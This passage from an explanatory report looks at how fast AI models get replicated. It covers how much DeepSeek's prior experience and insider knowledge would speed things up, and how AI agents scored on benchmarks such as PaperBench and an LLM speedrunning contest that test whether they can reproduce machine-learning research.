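DeepSeek's researchers already had experience, however. Johnston and Zegart found that members of the core team averaged more than 1,500 citations each. The company had also trained earlier models, and V3 reused important parts of V2's design. Its engineers could therefore learn from their own mistakes, as EleutherAI's had with GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Learning this way takes longer than hiring someone who has already made the mistakes, and it requires enough computing power for repeated attempts.

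### How much an insider could save

Comparing teams with and without insiders exaggerates the value of inside knowledge, because well-known researchers also attract investment. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, before releasing anything. A company that offers enormous salaries to OpenAI's researchers is usually also ready to spend heavily on chips.

Even an insider who could have prevented every breakdown, bug and failed setting on OPT-175B would have cut Meta's 23-month lag by only about two months. Persuading Meta to start a year earlier would have saved far more time, and someone who has seen a rival's unreleased results may be well placed to do that.

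Inside knowledge can also save money. Cottier estimates that about three-quarters of GPT-3's computing bill went to experiments and failed runs, which a team that already knew every setting could in theory have skipped. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the team would still need to run tests for a new cluster or different training text.

These limits come from a model whose main settings OpenAI had published. An insider should help more when the developer publishes almost nothing, as with OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1. Even so, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics within about four months.

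### AI agents

A group without experienced engineers can now give some of the work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested whether agents could reproduce machine-learning research.

OpenAI's PaperBench gave agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference to replicate. The agents had to write the code without seeing the authors' version, then run the experiments. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 separately marked items. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the marks on average. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning doctorates reached 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

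The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, comes closer to replicating a language model. Its tasks come from the public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, the agent started with the program behind one record and had to match the speed of the next. Some agents got no help, while others got a hint about what the next record-holder had changed, given as pseudocode, a description in words or a short mock research paper.

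This set-up measures how much a written description helps a replicator. Without hints, the agents recovered at most about a fifth of the improvement in speed. With hints, the best ones recovered roughly twice as much, but still less than half. Even with a correct description, the agents often could not write a working program, a problem human engineers also had with GPT-2's paper.

The models in both tests are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 78 on CAISI's PortBench, well ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2. Lambert thinks open-weight models have been good enough for open-ended work as agents since about GLM-5.2. PortBench tests programming rather than research, but much of the time spent replicating GPT-2 and GPT-3 went into writing and fixing programs. A beginner in Leahy's position could now have an agent read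 a library's source code and find an unfinished feature in minutes.

Agents should therefore help newcomers more than they help companies that already employ experts. However, a group that relies on open-weight models gets a weaker assistant than one that can pay for the best closed model. Agents also need chips to run experiments. A run in the GPT-2 contest takes minutes, so an agent can try many ideas in a day. But Susan Zhang found that many of the problems with OPT-175B were hard to reproduce at a smaller scale, and an agent would face the same difficulty. It could watch a run of that size around the clock and restart it after a fault, but each wrong guess about a setting would still use expensive cluster time.
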